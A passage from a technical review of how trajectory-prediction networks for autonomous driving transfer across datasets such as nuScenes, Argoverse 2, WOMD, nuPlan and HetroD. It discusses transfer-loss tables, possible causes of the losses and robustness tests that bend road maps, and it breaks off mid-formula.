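Gilles, Sabatini and colleagues (2022), in *Uncertainty estimation for Cross-dataset performance in Trajectory prediction*, tested two of the best networks of the time on four datasets: the first Argoverse, nuScenes, INTERACTION and Shifts, the dataset behind Yandex's competition. They wanted to find the dataset that best represents real driving and therefore transfers best. Park and colleagues report that the study used one second of history to predict the next three seconds, the longest that all four datasets allow, and found that transfer was limited.

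Predicting only three seconds ahead probably makes models seem to transfer better than they do, because the choices that depend on local roads and habits take longer to show. Feng and colleagues also complain that the 2022 study offered little insight into where the gap came from, and that its code was not public.

In *How Does Traffic Environment Quantitatively Affect the Autonomous Driving Prediction?*, Shao, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained a group of networks on each of six datasets recorded at junctions and tested every group on all six. Changing the dataset between training and testing strongly affected the errors, but so did the test scenes. Two datasets in which vehicles drove faster and accelerated harder were more difficult to predict, while a third, SIND, from China, had the lowest errors overall.

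### The UniTraj matrix

Feng and colleagues trained three attention networks, AutoBot (1.5 million weights), Wayformer (16.5 million) and MTR (60.1 million). The training sets contained 32,000 trajectories from nuScenes, 180,000 from Argoverse 2 and 1.8 million from WOMD. The table groups the results by test set, so each network's transfer loss is the difference between its score in a row and its score in the first row of that group. All scores are Brier-minFDE for the best of six modes.

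| Tested on | Trained on | MTR | Wayformer | AutoBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nuScenes | nuScenes | 2.86 | 3.06 | 3.36 |
| nuScenes | Argoverse 2 | 3.72 | 3.69 | 4.35 |
| nuScenes | WOMD | 3.10 | 3.12 | 3.73 |
| Argoverse 2 | Argoverse 2 | 2.08 | 2.38 | 2.51 |
| Argoverse 2 | nuScenes | 4.50 | 4.68 | 4.48 |
| Argoverse 2 | WOMD | 3.63 | 3.60 | 3.23 |
| WOMD | WOMD | 2.13 | 2.10 | 2.47 |
| WOMD | nuScenes | 7.38 | 7.16 | 6.89 |
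| WOMD | Argoverse 2 | 4.68 | 4.80 | 4.43 |

All 18 transfers produced a higher error than training on the test dataset. How much higher depends enormously on the route. For MTR, these are the increases over the network trained on the test dataset:

| Trained on | Tested on nuScenes | Tested on Argoverse 2 | Tested on WOMD |
|---|---|---|---|
| nuScenes | – | +116% | +246% |
| Argoverse 2 | +30% | – | +120% |
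| WOMD | +8% | +75% | – |

Training on nuScenes and testing on WOMD more than triples the error, while training on WOMD and testing on nuScenes raises it by only 8%. The size of the gap therefore depends on which dataset is used for training. The miss rate, the share of vehicles for which all six of MTR's modes ended more than 2 m from the true position, shows the same asymmetry. On WOMD, it was 71% with training on nuScenes, against 22% with training on WOMD. On nuScenes, training on WOMD instead of nuScenes raised it only from 41% to 43%.

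These percentages, if anything, understate the increase in error, because the confidence penalty in Brier-minFDE hardly changes when a network is tested on a new dataset. Moving MTR from WOMD to Argoverse 2 raised its plain minFDE by 87% (from 1.68 to 3.14 m), and moving it from nuScenes to WOMD raised it by 278%.

The 8% figure is low partly because the nuScenes training set is so small, so it makes transfer to nuScenes look easier than it is. When Feng and colleagues trained MTR on all three datasets together, it scored 2.27 on nuScenes. The WOMD network's 3.10 is 37% worse than that.

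The ranking of the networks also changed on new datasets. AutoBot, by far the smallest of the three, had the highest error on every dataset it trained on but the lowest on all four transfers to Argoverse 2 and WOMD. The clearest case was the transfer from WOMD to Argoverse 2, where its minFDE was 2.41 m, against 3.14 m for both larger networks. On transfers to nuScenes, it again had the highest error. A team that chose its network by error on the training dataset would often have picked the wrong one for a new dataset.

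Among the larger networks, MTR is unlikely to have been badly set up. Feng and colleagues ran their version under the official WOMD rules and got a minFDE of 1.24 m, against 1.23 m in the original publication, with nearly the same mAP. Wayformer's code is not public, so they wrote their own. Under the same rules, it had lower distance errors than their MTR, but its mAP was only 0.26 against MTR's 0.41, which suggests that its probabilities were poor. Its distance errors are therefore probably more reliable than its mAP.

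*RetroMotion* (2025) describes a later network, with 24 million weights, that was trained on WOMD and scored 3.51 on Argoverse 2, better than MTR and Wayformer but worse than AutoBot. Its miss rate of 31% was the lowest of the four, although its minFDE was 2.84 m. If the paper counted misses by the same 2 m rule, the network missed about as often as an MTR network trained on Argoverse 2 (30%), but by a much larger distance. *RetroMotion* gives no score for the same design trained on Argoverse 2, so the transfer loss can't be calculated.

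### The same number of examples from each dataset

WOMD contributed 56 times as many trajectories as nuScenes, so its advantage might come from its size. To check this, Feng and colleagues trained AutoBot again on 30,000 random samples from each dataset.

| Trained on 30,000 samples from | Tested on nuScenes | Tested on Argoverse 2 | Tested on WOMD |
|---|---|---|---|
| nuScenes | 3.38 | 4.48 | 6.88 |
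| Argoverse 2 | 4.67 | 2.90 | 5.07 |
| WOMD | 4.42 | 4.04 | 3.22 |

The order stayed the same, with an average transfer loss of 1.09 for the network trained on WOMD, 1.57 for Argoverse 2 and 2.62 for nuScenes. Feng and colleagues conclude that dataset size alone does not explain why WOMD transfers best, and the table supports this conclusion.

Training-set size does explain part of the difference between the two directions, though. The network trained on WOMD had a loss on nuScenes of 0.37 with its full training set and 1.04 with 30,000 samples. AutoBot's loss going from nuScenes to WOMD was 12 times its loss in the other direction with the full training sets, and about 3.5 times with training sets of equal size.

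The nuScenes row is a useful check on noise, since cutting 32,000 examples to 30,000 barely changes the training set. Its scores changed by 0.02 or less between the two experiments, far less than the differences between rows.

But 30,000 samples from nuScenes are less varied than 30,000 from WOMD. The nuScenes trajectories come from at most 1,000 scenes of 20 seconds, so each scene contains more than 30 of them on average, often at the same junction and in the same queue of cars. Random draws from WOMD are spread over tens of thousands of separate segments. The WOMD sample therefore probably still covered many times more distinct situations, and matching the number of scenes would have been a stricter test.

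### What the datasets contain

Feng and colleagues attribute WOMD's lead to its variety, which they measured in two ways. They first sorted trajectories by shape. Straight driving is the most common shape in all three datasets, at 54 to 68% of trajectories, but left and right turns make up about twice as large a share of WOMD as of the other two.

The second measure is Kalman difficulty, the final error of a Kalman filter's forecast. For the car in the junction example, it would be near zero for driving straight on and about 29 m for the left turn. The share of trajectories below 10 m was about 24% in WOMD, 42% in nuScenes and 46% in Argoverse 2. Above 10 m, trajectories quickly become rare in nuScenes and Argoverse 2 but remain common in WOMD up to 50 m.

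This fits the asymmetry. A network trained mostly on cars that carry on as before has learned from few examples of turns and hard braking, which are common in WOMD's test data. A network trained on WOMD has already learned from straight driving like that in nuScenes. WOMD's variety comes partly from Waymo's selection rules, so it reflects what the organisers put into the dataset more than what happens on the streets of six American cities.

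Variety explains second place less well. Argoverse 2 and nuScenes have similar shares of turns, and nuScenes is slightly more demanding by Kalman difficulty. Yet models trained on nuScenes transfer much worse than those trained on Argoverse 2, even when the training sets are the same size. Something that neither measure captures must matter, possibly the small number of scenes in nuScenes.

With only three datasets, almost any property on which WOMD ranks first will seem to explain the result. Feng and colleagues did not run a more direct test, which would be to draw a sample from WOMD with the same proportions of straight driving and easy cases as nuScenes and see whether WOMD's advantage disappeared.

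### Changing only the city

A matrix of datasets can show that a loss exists and in which direction it is greater, but not which difference between the datasets causes it. nuScenes and WOMD differ in cities, sensors, labelling, selection rules and number of scenes, and each cell gives a single number for their combined effect. Adding a fourth dataset adds more differences. To narrow down the causes, an experimenter has to hold some of these factors fixed.

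Feng and colleagues used nuPlan, a multi-city dataset for testing planning software. The same organisation recorded and processed all of it, so sensors and labelling should differ little between cities. They took 10,000 samples each from Pittsburgh, Boston and Singapore, and trained AutoBot on one city at a time. The scores are again Brier-minFDE.

| Trained in | Tested in Pittsburgh | Tested in Boston | Tested in Singapore |
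|---|---|---|---|
| Pittsburgh | 2.4 | 2.7 | 3.5 |
| Boston | 4.1 | 2.2 | 3.4 |
| Singapore | 4.9 | 3.5 | 2.1 |

Every transfer again raised the error, by 0.5 to 2.5. The network trained on data from Singapore did worst on average, which Feng and colleagues say is expected because people in Singapore drive on the left.

Driving side can't be the whole cause, because the Boston network did worse in Pittsburgh (4.1), where traffic also drives on the right, than in Singapore (3.4), where it drives on the left. This isn't just because Pittsburgh is harder to predict, since the transfer loss was also larger there (1.7 against 1.3). The loss between the two American cities depends on direction, as the Pittsburgh network lost only 0.5 in Boston.

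The columns allow a rough estimate of how much Singapore adds to the loss. The network trained in Singapore scored 0.8 worse than the one from Pittsburgh when tested in Boston, and 0.8 worse than the one from Boston when tested in Pittsburgh. Training in Singapore, with its left-hand traffic and other differences, therefore worsened the score by about 0.8 more than training in the other American city did. In Pittsburgh, that is less than a third of the Singapore network's total loss of 2.5. The network from Boston also had most of that loss, so Pittsburgh has something that training in either of the other cities doesn't prepare a network for. Feng and colleagues do not say what that might be.

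This estimate comes from single training runs of one small network, with scores rounded to one decimal place. Mirroring the Singapore recordings, as De Cristofaro and colleagues did with their Hong Kong highway tracks, would have tested the effect of driving side directly.

The scores on the diagonal, where AutoBot was tested on the same city it was trained on, are also suspiciously good. They range from 2.1 to 2.4 with 10,000 samples per city, whereas in the equal-size experiment AutoBot scored 2.9 to 3.4 on the dataset it was trained on, with three times as many samples. nuPlan may be easier, but the network may also have partly learned particular streets, because nuPlan has no official division into training and test scenes for forecasting and samples from one city can easily share junctions. If so, some of the loss in the other columns occurs because a network can't have learned the streets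 of a city it wasn't trained on.

A network trained on the test dataset may also have the advantage of training on the same locations it is tested on. *STEP* (2025), a platform for comparing forecasters, tests networks trained on Argoverse 2 on a random part of rounD, a set of drone recordings of German roundabouts, and compares them with networks of the same designs trained on the rest of rounD. This is the right comparison for measuring a transfer loss, but because the split is random, the second group has trained on traffic from the roundabouts in the test. Part of their advantage comes from learning where drivers at those roundabouts usually slow down and leave. That advantage is relevant to a company that plans to collect data in every city it serves, but it makes the loss look too large to a company that wants to know how well its network handles roundabouts in general.

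### A second comparison of Argoverse 2 and WOMD

Yao and colleagues seem to have reached the opposite conclusion about WOMD. They trained three designs on 472,000 WOMD scenes and tested them on Argoverse 2. The networks transferred worse than in an earlier experiment that went from Argoverse 2 to WOMD, although the researchers had expected more data to improve transfer. The largest network, QCNet, had a best-of-six final error 74% higher on Argoverse 2 than on WOMD. The two directions differed most for EP-Q, their own small network, which describes tracks as smooth curves. Its average error with one guess barely changed from Argoverse 2 to WOMD, but rose by 78% from WOMD to Argoverse 2.

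These figures compare each network with its own home score, so they are not transfer losses. Yao and colleagues also report the home scores, which are enough to rebuild the full matrix for EP-Q, here with its average error in metres over 4.1 seconds:

| Trained on | Tested on Argoverse 2 | Tested on WOMD |
|---|---|---|
| Argoverse 2 | 1.16 | 1.14 |
| WOMD | 1.46 | 0.82 |

Down the columns, which compare networks on the same test set, training on the other dataset increases the error by 0.30 m on Argoverse 2 and 0.32 m on WOMD. Along the rows, which compare each network's scores on the two test sets, the network trained on Argoverse 2 appears to transfer perfectly and the one trained on WOMD terribly. This is mostly because the WOMD scenes in this format are easier, so a network trained on Argoverse 2 can be much less accurate on them than one trained on WOMD and still match its own score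 on Argoverse 2.

The columns do not quite match Feng and colleagues' results, though. In their matrix, MTR lost 2.55 when trained on Argoverse 2 and tested on WOMD, and 1.55 the other way around, so WOMD was clearly the better training set. For EP-Q the two drops are about equal. The studies used different networks and different measures, and EP-Q's Argoverse 2 version came from the earlier experiment, which had a different prediction horizon. Any of these differences might be responsible.

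Yao and colleagues suggest that the conversion itself is another possible cause. Waymo picked its agents because they do something interesting during the eight seconds after a one-second history. Yao and colleagues lengthened the history to five seconds to match Argoverse 2, which leaves only the last 4.1 seconds to predict. Suppose the car at the junction starts to brake two seconds into the recording and has finished its left turn by the fifth. Under Waymo's rules a network has to predict the turn, but in the converted data the turn is part of the history and the network only has to predict the car driving away down a side street. Feng and colleagues kept six seconds to predict, so less of the difficult behaviour fell within the history. If this explanation is right, a network learns less about turning and braking from the converted WOMD than it would from the original, and converting the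 data to make the datasets comparable changed which one was better for training.

Companies have found drops in accuracy on their own data too. *Beyond Features* (2025) compares QCNet networks trained on Argoverse 2 and on L4, a separate dataset that has the same structure but includes rural roads and speeds of up to 150 km/h. Each network was more accurate than the other on the dataset it was trained on, and errors were generally higher on L4. At such speeds, an error of a few percent in the speed estimate moves the predicted endpoint by several metres, so part of the difference between datasets would appear even if a network had learned both equally well.

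Yao and colleagues also suspect measurement noise, which they had found to be lower in WOMD than in Argoverse 2. A network trained on clean tracks could predict poorly on noisy ones, while going from noisy tracks to clean ones would be easier. They say that both explanations are so closely tied to the datasets that they could not vary one while holding the other fixed, and they leave the cause open.

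## Which differences between datasets cause the loss

Networks trained on WOMD transferred worse than networks trained on Argoverse 2, and Yao and colleagues proposed longer histories and cleaner tracks in WOMD as causes. The size of the difference depends on how the loss of accuracy is calculated.

### Two ways of counting

When a design moves from dataset A to dataset B, the increase over its home score is the sum of two parts:

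E(A, B) − E(A, A) = [E(A, B) − E(B, B)] + [E(B, B) − E(A, A)]

The left side is the figure Yao and colleagues report. The first bracket is the transfer loss, and the second is the difference between the design's two home scores, which changes sign when the transfer goes the other way.

The average error of EP-Q, the small polynomial network, with one guess is 1.16 m at home on Argoverse 2 and 0.82 m at home on WOMD, so the move to WOMD looks easier than it is and the move back looks harder:

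Argoverse 2 to WOMD: −0.02 m = 0.32 m − 0.34 m

WOMD to Argoverse 2: +0.64 m = 0.30 m + 0.34 m

When tested on WOMD, an EP-Q network trained on Argoverse 2 has a 39% higher error than one trained on WOMD. When tested on Argoverse 2, an EP-Q network trained on WOMD has a 26% higher error than one trained on Argoverse 2.

Yao's dissertation, *Long-term Traffic Scene Prediction via Polynomial Representations in Autonomous Driving*, contains the errors needed to repeat the calculation for three more networks. EP-F, a second version of the polynomial network, concentrates on the one agent marked for prediction, as Forecast-MAE does, while EP-Q and QCNet train on all agents equally. The percentages again refer to the average error of a single guess over 4.1 seconds.

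| Network | Argoverse 2 to WOMD, over own home score | WOMD to Argoverse 2, over own home score | Argoverse 2 to WOMD, transfer loss | WOMD to Argoverse 2, transfer loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EP-Q | −2% | +78% | +39% | +26% |
| EP-F | +22% | +85% | +59% | +41% |
| Forecast-MAE | +76% | +82% | +96% | +63% |
| QCNet | +46% | +102% | +60% | +84% |

WOMD is the worse training set for all four networks when measured against home scores, but the better one for three of the four when measured by transfer loss. It was also better by transfer loss for the networks Feng and colleagues tested. The final errors and the best-of-six errors give the same three-to-one split.

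QCNet is the exception, and its WOMD training was restricted. Full WOMD scenes did not fit into 192 GB of graphics memory, so Yao limited each scene to 50 agents and 150 map elements. The limit probably matters little. The 2025 paper had allowed only 80 map elements, and raising the number to 150 reduced QCNet's best-of-six average error on Argoverse 2 only from 0.70 to 0.68 m. Any effect could make QCNet less accurate when it moves from WOMD to Argoverse 2. It could also make the loss in the opposite direction look smaller, because the baseline there is the network trained on the restricted WOMD scenes.

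Two details weaken the case for WOMD as the better training set. The networks trained on Argoverse 2 learned to predict six seconds but were tested on only the first 4.1, while those trained on WOMD learned to predict exactly 4.1. If training on the longer task reduces accuracy in the early seconds, every network trained on Argoverse 2 has a slightly inflated error, which makes WOMD look better in both directions of transfer. EP-Q is also a weak baseline on Argoverse 2, where QCNet's error is only 0.90 m when it is trained on the same dataset. Compared with the best network trained on each test set's own dataset, EP-Q's loss is 62% from WOMD to Argoverse 2 and 39% the other way. These experiments are good evidence that networks trained on WOMD don't transfer badly, but they don't establish that WOMD is the better training set.

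### Task difficulty, noise and maps

Whatever its direction, a transfer loss of 0.3 to 0.9 m remains for every network in the table, and it needs a cause.

Yao and colleagues checked the premise of their history-length explanation, which is that the conversion to five seconds of history made WOMD easier. For each agent they divided its displacement over the next 4.1 seconds by the distance it would have covered at its current speed:

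d = R · (p(end) − p(start)) / (|v| · 4.1 s)

R rotates the displacement so that the first number is along the agent's heading and the second is sideways. An agent that holds its velocity has d = (1, 0). A car at 10 m/s would cover 41 m at constant velocity, so if it brakes and turns and ends up 25 m ahead and 12 m to the left, d is (0.61, 0.29). The values of d scatter more widely when the forecast starts after 1.1 seconds, as Waymo intended, than when it starts after five, so the converted task is easier. That helps to explain the low home errors on WOMD, but the effect on transfer is still a guess. One could test it by training one network on the early windows and another on the late ones, then comparing them on Argoverse 2.

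In the dissertation, Yao estimated the noise in the recorded positions by fitting smooth polynomial curves to five-second tracks and calculating how much random error would explain the scatter around the curves. For vehicles, the part of the error that doesn't depend on distance from the sensor was 4.4 cm in Argoverse 2 and 1.7 cm in WOMD. The error in the measured distance to a vehicle 40 m away was 8.5 cm in Argoverse 2 and 4.2 cm in WOMD. Yao also filtered out tracks with physically implausible motion, which made up 0.86% of the vehicle tracks in Argoverse 2 and 0.05% in WOMD.

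Position errors of a few centimetres could cause a loss of 30 cm or more, because networks infer speed from positions. If the errors were independent from one reading to the next, the speed calculated from two positions 0.1 s apart would typically be off by 0.6 m/s in Argoverse 2 and 0.2 m/s in WOMD. Over 4.1 seconds, that adds up to 2.5 m and 1.0 m. Real errors are smaller, since tracking software smooths positions and a network can average over 50 of them. Noise is still a credible cause. Yao proposes testing this by adding artificial noise to the clean dataset and training again, but did not run the test.

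If noise or task difficulty explained the asymmetry, transfer from WOMD to Argoverse 2 should also be worse than the reverse. Measured by transfer loss, this is true only for QCNet. Both factors may well contribute to the loss in each direction, but the asymmetry they were meant to explain mostly disappears on this measure.

The dissertation adds training settings as a third candidate. Yao trained all the networks on WOMD with settings, such as the learning rate, that were tuned for Argoverse 2. If better settings would have lowered the home errors on WOMD, the losses from Argoverse 2 to WOMD are larger than those in the table.

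The maps differ too. Yao compared 5,000 random lane segments from each dataset and found that those in WOMD are longer and more curved. WOMD also represents even straight lanes with many closely spaced points, while Argoverse 2 uses few points for them. QCNet and Forecast-MAE take these points directly as input. The polynomial networks represent each lane as a smooth curve, which looks the same however many points the dataset supplied. They also represent each track as a curve, which removes jitter.

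This makes the polynomial networks a rough probe of the cause. Each has a counterpart that uses the other agents in training in the same way, and the transfer losses in metres are:

| Pair | Argoverse 2 to WOMD | WOMD to Argoverse 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast-MAE (points) | 0.86 | 0.63 |
| EP-F (curves) | 0.49 | 0.44 |
| QCNet (points) | 0.49 | 0.76 |
| EP-Q (curves) | 0.32 | 0.30 |

The polynomial networks, which read curves, lost less accuracy in all four comparisons. They are also far smaller, with about 0.3 million weights against 1.9 million for Forecast-MAE and several times that for QCNet, and a smaller network has less capacity to memorise details specific to one dataset. Yao, Yan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Driving via Polynomial Representations*, therefore shrank both competitors to about the same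 size. The polynomial networks still lost less accuracy when moved to WOMD. Some of the loss seems to come from fine detail that a curve discards. It is unclear whether that detail is jitter in the tracks or the spacing of the map points, because all the polynomial versions use curves for both.

### Measuring the distance between 24 datasets

Comparing 24 datasets makes it possible to check which measurable differences go along with large errors, whereas with only two, any difference between them could be the cause. Westny and colleagues trained one network on all their datasets together. It takes as input an agent's past track, its neighbours and, where available, the map, and compresses them into 32 numbers, called an embedding. The network has to reconstruct the past and predict the future from the embedding, so the embedding must contain the information that matters for forecasting. Agents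 in similar situations get similar embeddings, whichever dataset they come from.

Westny and colleagues then described each dataset as a bell-shaped cloud in this 32-dimensional space, with a centre μ and a covariance matrix Σ that records how widely the cloud spreads in each direction. They measured the distance between two clouds by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For two bell-shaped clouds, with T as the test dataset and S as the source, meaning the training dataset, it is

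D(T‖S) = ½ · [tr(Σ_S⁻¹ Σ_T) + (μ_S − μ_T)ᵀ Σ_S⁻¹ (μ_S − μ_T) − 32 + ln(det Σ_S / det Σ_T)]

The first term is large if the test data vary in directions where the training data hardly vary. The second is large if the centres are far apart compared with the spread of the training data. The last term compares the volumes of the two clouds, and subtracting 32 makes D zero for identical datasets.

The formula gives a different result when the training and test sets are swapped. Consider a one-dimensional example with two clouds that have the same centre, a narrow one with a spread of 1 and a wide one with a spread of 10. Training on the wide cloud and testing on the narrow one gives D = ½ · (0.01 − 1 + 4.6) = 1.8. Training on the narrow cloud and testing on the wide one gives D = ½ · (100 − 1 − 4.6) = 47. The second value is larger because the wide cloud covers the narrow one, while most of the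 wide cloud lies where the narrow one has no data.

nuScenes and WOMD behave like the narrow and the wide cloud. The divergence is 358 for testing on nuScenes after training on WOMD, and 36,602 for the reverse. In a two-dimensional picture of the embeddings, nuScenes fills a small region inside the area that the other city datasets cover. The direction agrees with the errors that Feng and colleagues measured.

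The ratio of about 100 means little, however, because a dataset hardly varies in some of the 32 directions, and dividing by a spread near zero makes D very large. Westny and colleagues limited this effect by keeping the 16 widest directions and adding a small constant spread to all of them. A much smaller constant raised the median divergence about 875-fold, but the ranking of dataset pairs by divergence then predicted the errors slightly better. They also trained a second embedding network without WOMD and two other datasets. With that network, D was 134 and 968 for the same two transfers, so the same transfer still had the larger divergence, but the ratio fell to about seven.

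### What the correlation can show

Westny and colleagues trained a reduced QCNet, with 1.35 million weights, on each of 24 datasets and tested it on the other 23. Across the 552 pairs, the rank correlation between divergence and best-of-six average error over three seconds was 0.81, where 1 means the two rankings are identical and 0 means they are unrelated. Using only the ratio of the datasets' mean speeds instead of divergence gave 0.62. Three measures that stay the same when the training and test datasets are swapped gave 0.41 to 0.48.

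The 95% confidence interval for the 0.81 runs from 0.78 to 0.84, about as wide as 552 independent measurements would give. But the pairs are not independent, because each dataset appears in 46 of them and one difficult test set raises 23 errors at once. With only 24 independent observations, the margin would be about ±0.14 instead of ±0.03. The correct margin is somewhere between the two.

The datasets also fall into groups. Five of the 24 are parts of the same small collection of pedestrian recordings and hardly differ in the embedding, while pedestrian and highway datasets are very far apart. Knowing only whether each dataset contains pedestrians, highways or city streets is enough to put many of the pairs in roughly the right order.

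Another problem is that the correlation uses the raw error on the test dataset. A varied dataset such as WOMD is hard for other datasets to cover, and hard to predict even for a network trained on it. Part of the 0.81 correlation may therefore reflect the test dataset's difficulty, which the transfer loss would subtract.

Another experiment by Westny and colleagues avoids this problem. For each test dataset, they used a simple rule to pick one of 23 candidate training datasets, then checked how well it did compared with the others. All the candidates were tested on the same scenes, so the difficulty of those scenes doesn't affect the comparison.

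| Rule for choosing the training dataset | Average rank of the choice | Choice among the best three | Average extra error over the best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest divergence | 3.0 | 83% | 21% |
| Closest mean speed | 6.3 | 38% | 70% |
| Largest dataset | 9.1 | 21% | 243% |
| Random | 11.9 | 13% | 667% |

The divergence rule chose one of the three best source datasets for 20 of the 24 test sets. The five pedestrian sets are easy cases because each has four near-copies to choose from, but the rule was also right on at least 15 of the other 19. This is the most convincing result in the study. The rule in the third row picks the largest dataset, which is WOMD for every test set except WOMD itself. Its average rank is nine, so WOMD's size and variety do not make it a good source for highways and footpaths.

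Westny and colleagues chose some settings of the measure, such as the number of directions kept, using the same 552 pairs, so 0.81 is somewhat optimistic. Embeddings with 16, 64 or 128 numbers gave 0.74 to 0.78, still above the result for speed.

The divergence is less satisfying as an explanation, because it blends road shape, speed, crowding and behaviour into one number, and none of the 32 dimensions has a name. To find out what it adds, Westny and colleagues fitted the errors with the divergence and five simple statistics: dataset size, mean speed, agents per scene, mix of agent types and length of history. They used a penalty that drives the weights of weak predictors to zero. Only the divergence and mean speed kept their weight under a strong penalty. Mean speed did so partly because errors in metres grow with speed.

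The highway datasets offer a hint that behaviour matters. Three German datasets (highD, exiD and A43) overlap in the embedding. AD4CHE, a Chinese drone dataset that its makers used to study congestion, is close to the two NGSIM roads in California, which were recorded in dense traffic with a different kind of camera almost two decades earlier. The state of the traffic seems to matter more here than the country or the camera.

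### Drones and instrumented cars

Tracks recorded from cars have gaps where other vehicles block the view, but drone tracks mostly don't. Chen, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *HetroD*, tested whether this difference affects transfer. Their dataset has 17.5 hours of drone video from six places in Taiwan and 65,400 tracks, 70% of them from pedestrians, cyclists and scooter riders. They trained MTR on it, on the Chinese drone dataset SIND, and on two datasets recorded from cars. The table gives the final error, including the Brier penalty for low confidence.

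| Trained on | Tested on HetroD (drone) | Tested on SIND (drone) | Tested on WOMD (car) | Tested on nuScenes (car) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HetroD | 0.44 | 3.71 | 26.49 | 21.39 |
| SIND | 3.30 | 2.06 | 26.34 | 16.07 |
| WOMD (30% of it) | 6.71 | 4.26 | 2.28 | 4.01 |
| nuScenes | 6.76 | 5.14 | 10.43 | 2.95 |

Networks tested on a drone dataset do better if they were trained on another drone dataset than on a car dataset. On HetroD, the transfer loss is 2.9 for networks trained on SIND, the other drone dataset, and 6.3 for networks trained on either car dataset. Networks trained on drone data fail badly on car data. Chen and colleagues attribute the pattern to viewpoint. They ruled out a mismatch in typical endpoints as the cause. MTR starts its search from a list of typical endpoints, and the gap stayed large when they gave it the list from the test dataset.

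Viewpoint is not the only thing the drone datasets share, though. Both come from busy East Asian streets, and vulnerable road users make up 62% of the agents in SIND and 70% in HetroD, against 20% in nuScenes and 12% in WOMD. Chen and colleagues' own breakdown by agent type suggests that this matters a great deal:

| HetroD agents | Share of test cases | Error, trained on WOMD | Error, trained on HetroD |
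|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicles | 39% | 3.64 | 0.83 |
| Two-wheelers | 52% | 8.69 | 1.16 |
| Pedestrians | 9% | 2.85 | 0.26 |

Two-wheelers account for about half the cases in HetroD but roughly three quarters of the total loss. This suggests that the viewpoint is not the main cause, since it should affect cars nearly as much as scooters. A more likely cause is that WOMD contains few riders who weave between cars. WOMD's variety helped on nuScenes but not on HetroD, where the network trained on nuScenes did about as well as the one trained on WOMD. With Wayformer, training on nuScenes gave a lower error (9.37 against 10.75).

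The cause of the 2.8 loss for vehicles is less clear. It could be the viewpoint, unfamiliar junctions, or the way cars drive when scooters surround them. Gaps in tracks alone can't explain the errors of 16 or more on car data. A more probable cause is that the networks were trained on a few crowded junctions, with little fast driving over long distances.

The embeddings of Westny and colleagues are also evidence against viewpoint as a main cause, because several drone datasets, including SIND, had low divergence from nuScenes, Argoverse 2 and WOMD. The decisive experiment would be to record the same traffic at a junction from both a drone and an instrumented car driving through it, and then train a separate network on each set of tracks. None of these studies did this.

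### Place, hour and weather

Chen and colleagues ran a better-controlled experiment within their own dataset, where drone type, country, software and map format stay the same. They first divided the recordings at random, so that training and test scenes came from the same places. Then they tested the network on places that were not in its training data. Finally, they trained on the hours from 7 to 9 a.m. and tested on the quieter hour before noon.

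| Split | MTR | Wayformer |
|---|---|---|
| Same places, random split | 0.44 | 0.75 |
| New places | 1.17 (+166%) | 1.53 (+104%) |
| New time of day | 0.42 (−5%) | 0.76 (+1%) |

Testing in a new place more than doubled the error, while testing at a new hour barely changed it. This fits Feng and colleagues' experiment with three cities in nuPlan, where accuracy also fell from city to city although one organisation made all the recordings. The error of 0.44 on the random split, penalty included, is so low that the test set probably contained near-duplicates of training scenes, such as a scooter right behind one in the training set. In that case, part of the 166% increase comes from the random split being too easy a test. The new places may also be harder to predict, but no network was trained on them for comparison.

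Even if we accept the increase of 0.73 for MTR, it is small compared with the loss of 6.3 from WOMD, so an unfamiliar junction in the same country is only a small part of what makes HetroD hard for a network trained in American cities. The time-of-day experiment compares two daylight periods, so it covers a change in traffic volume at a known junction but not darkness or rain.

Weather is the least studied difference. *Shifts* (Malinin, Band and colleagues, 2021) introduced the dataset used in Yandex's competition. Its training data come from Moscow in dry weather, and it is split by known differences, whereas most other datasets are split at random. Each recording is labelled with its conditions, but the labels are meant for analysing results and not for building the network, because a car on the road meets conditions that nobody labelled beforehand.

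The standard split changes city and weather together, so researchers can't tell how much of a higher error on the shifted part comes from each. The labels allow other splits, for instance one that keeps the city fixed and changes only the weather. Even then, two effects would be mixed, because snow makes people drive more slowly and also degrades the sensor readings from which the tracks come. Malinin and colleagues also warn that a shifted example is not always a difficult one. For example, a network can do well on a snowy street where everyone drives straight and badly on a rare manoeuvre in dry Moscow.

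### Isolated and mixed causes

These experiments kept the recording method and the processing constant only when they varied place or time of day. Each of the other differences changed along with at least one other possible cause of the loss.

| Suspected cause | Closest comparison | What else changes |
|---|---|---|
| Place | New sites in HetroD; three cities in nuPlan | Difficulty of the test scenes; possible overlap of streets in the home scores |
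| Time of day | Morning and midday in HetroD | Little, but both are in daylight |
| Size of training set | 30,000 samples each from nuScenes, Argoverse 2 and WOMD | Number of distinct scenes |
| Mix of road users | Errors by agent type in HetroD | Country, viewpoint, road layout |
| Viewpoint | Drone and car datasets | Mix of road users, country, speed |
| Track noise | Argoverse 2 and WOMD | Task difficulty, maps, tuning |
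| Map format | Networks that read points or curves | Smoothing of the tracks |
| Selection of agents and length of history | WOMD after 1.1 and after 5 seconds | No transfer test |
| Weather | Standard split of Shifts | City |

Track noise and map format would be easy to separate from the other causes, because researchers can alter recorded tracks and maps on a computer while keeping everything else the same.

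## Altering the road or the tracks given to a trained model

An altered-input test runs a trained network twice on the same scene, first with the recorded inputs and then with one of them changed. The weights, the agent and the rest of the scene stay the same, so any difference between the two forecasts comes from the change. The hard part is deciding what the correct forecast is for the changed input. Adding a few centimetres of noise to a car's track doesn't affect where the car went, so the recorded future is still the correct answer. If the shape of the road is changed, however, there is no recording of what the driver would have done.

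### Bending the road

Bahari, Saadatnejad and colleagues (2022), in *Vehicle trajectory prediction works, but not everywhere*, got around this problem by checking only whether the predicted path stayed on the road. They took scenes from the first Argoverse dataset, with two seconds of history and a three-second horizon, and turned each one so that the car drives along the x-axis. Then they shifted every point of the map sideways:

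(x, y) → (x, y + f(x − 5))

The function f is zero for negative inputs, so the road is unchanged up to 5 m ahead of the car. Beyond that, f takes one of three forms. The smooth turn follows a power curve, f(x) = a · x^c, for a length L and then continues straight in its new direction. The double turn adds an opposite turn further on, so the road ends up parallel to its original course. The ripple road curves from side to side in a cosine wave.

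In one example from the paper, L is 10 m, a is 0.002 and c is 3. With these values, the road turns by 31° within 10 m, and the lane shifts 11 m sideways at a point 30 m ahead of the car.

A car that is going too fast can't follow such a bend, and a forecast that leaves the road would then be right. Bahari and colleagues therefore slow the car's past track whenever its speed exceeds

v_max = √(μ · g · R)

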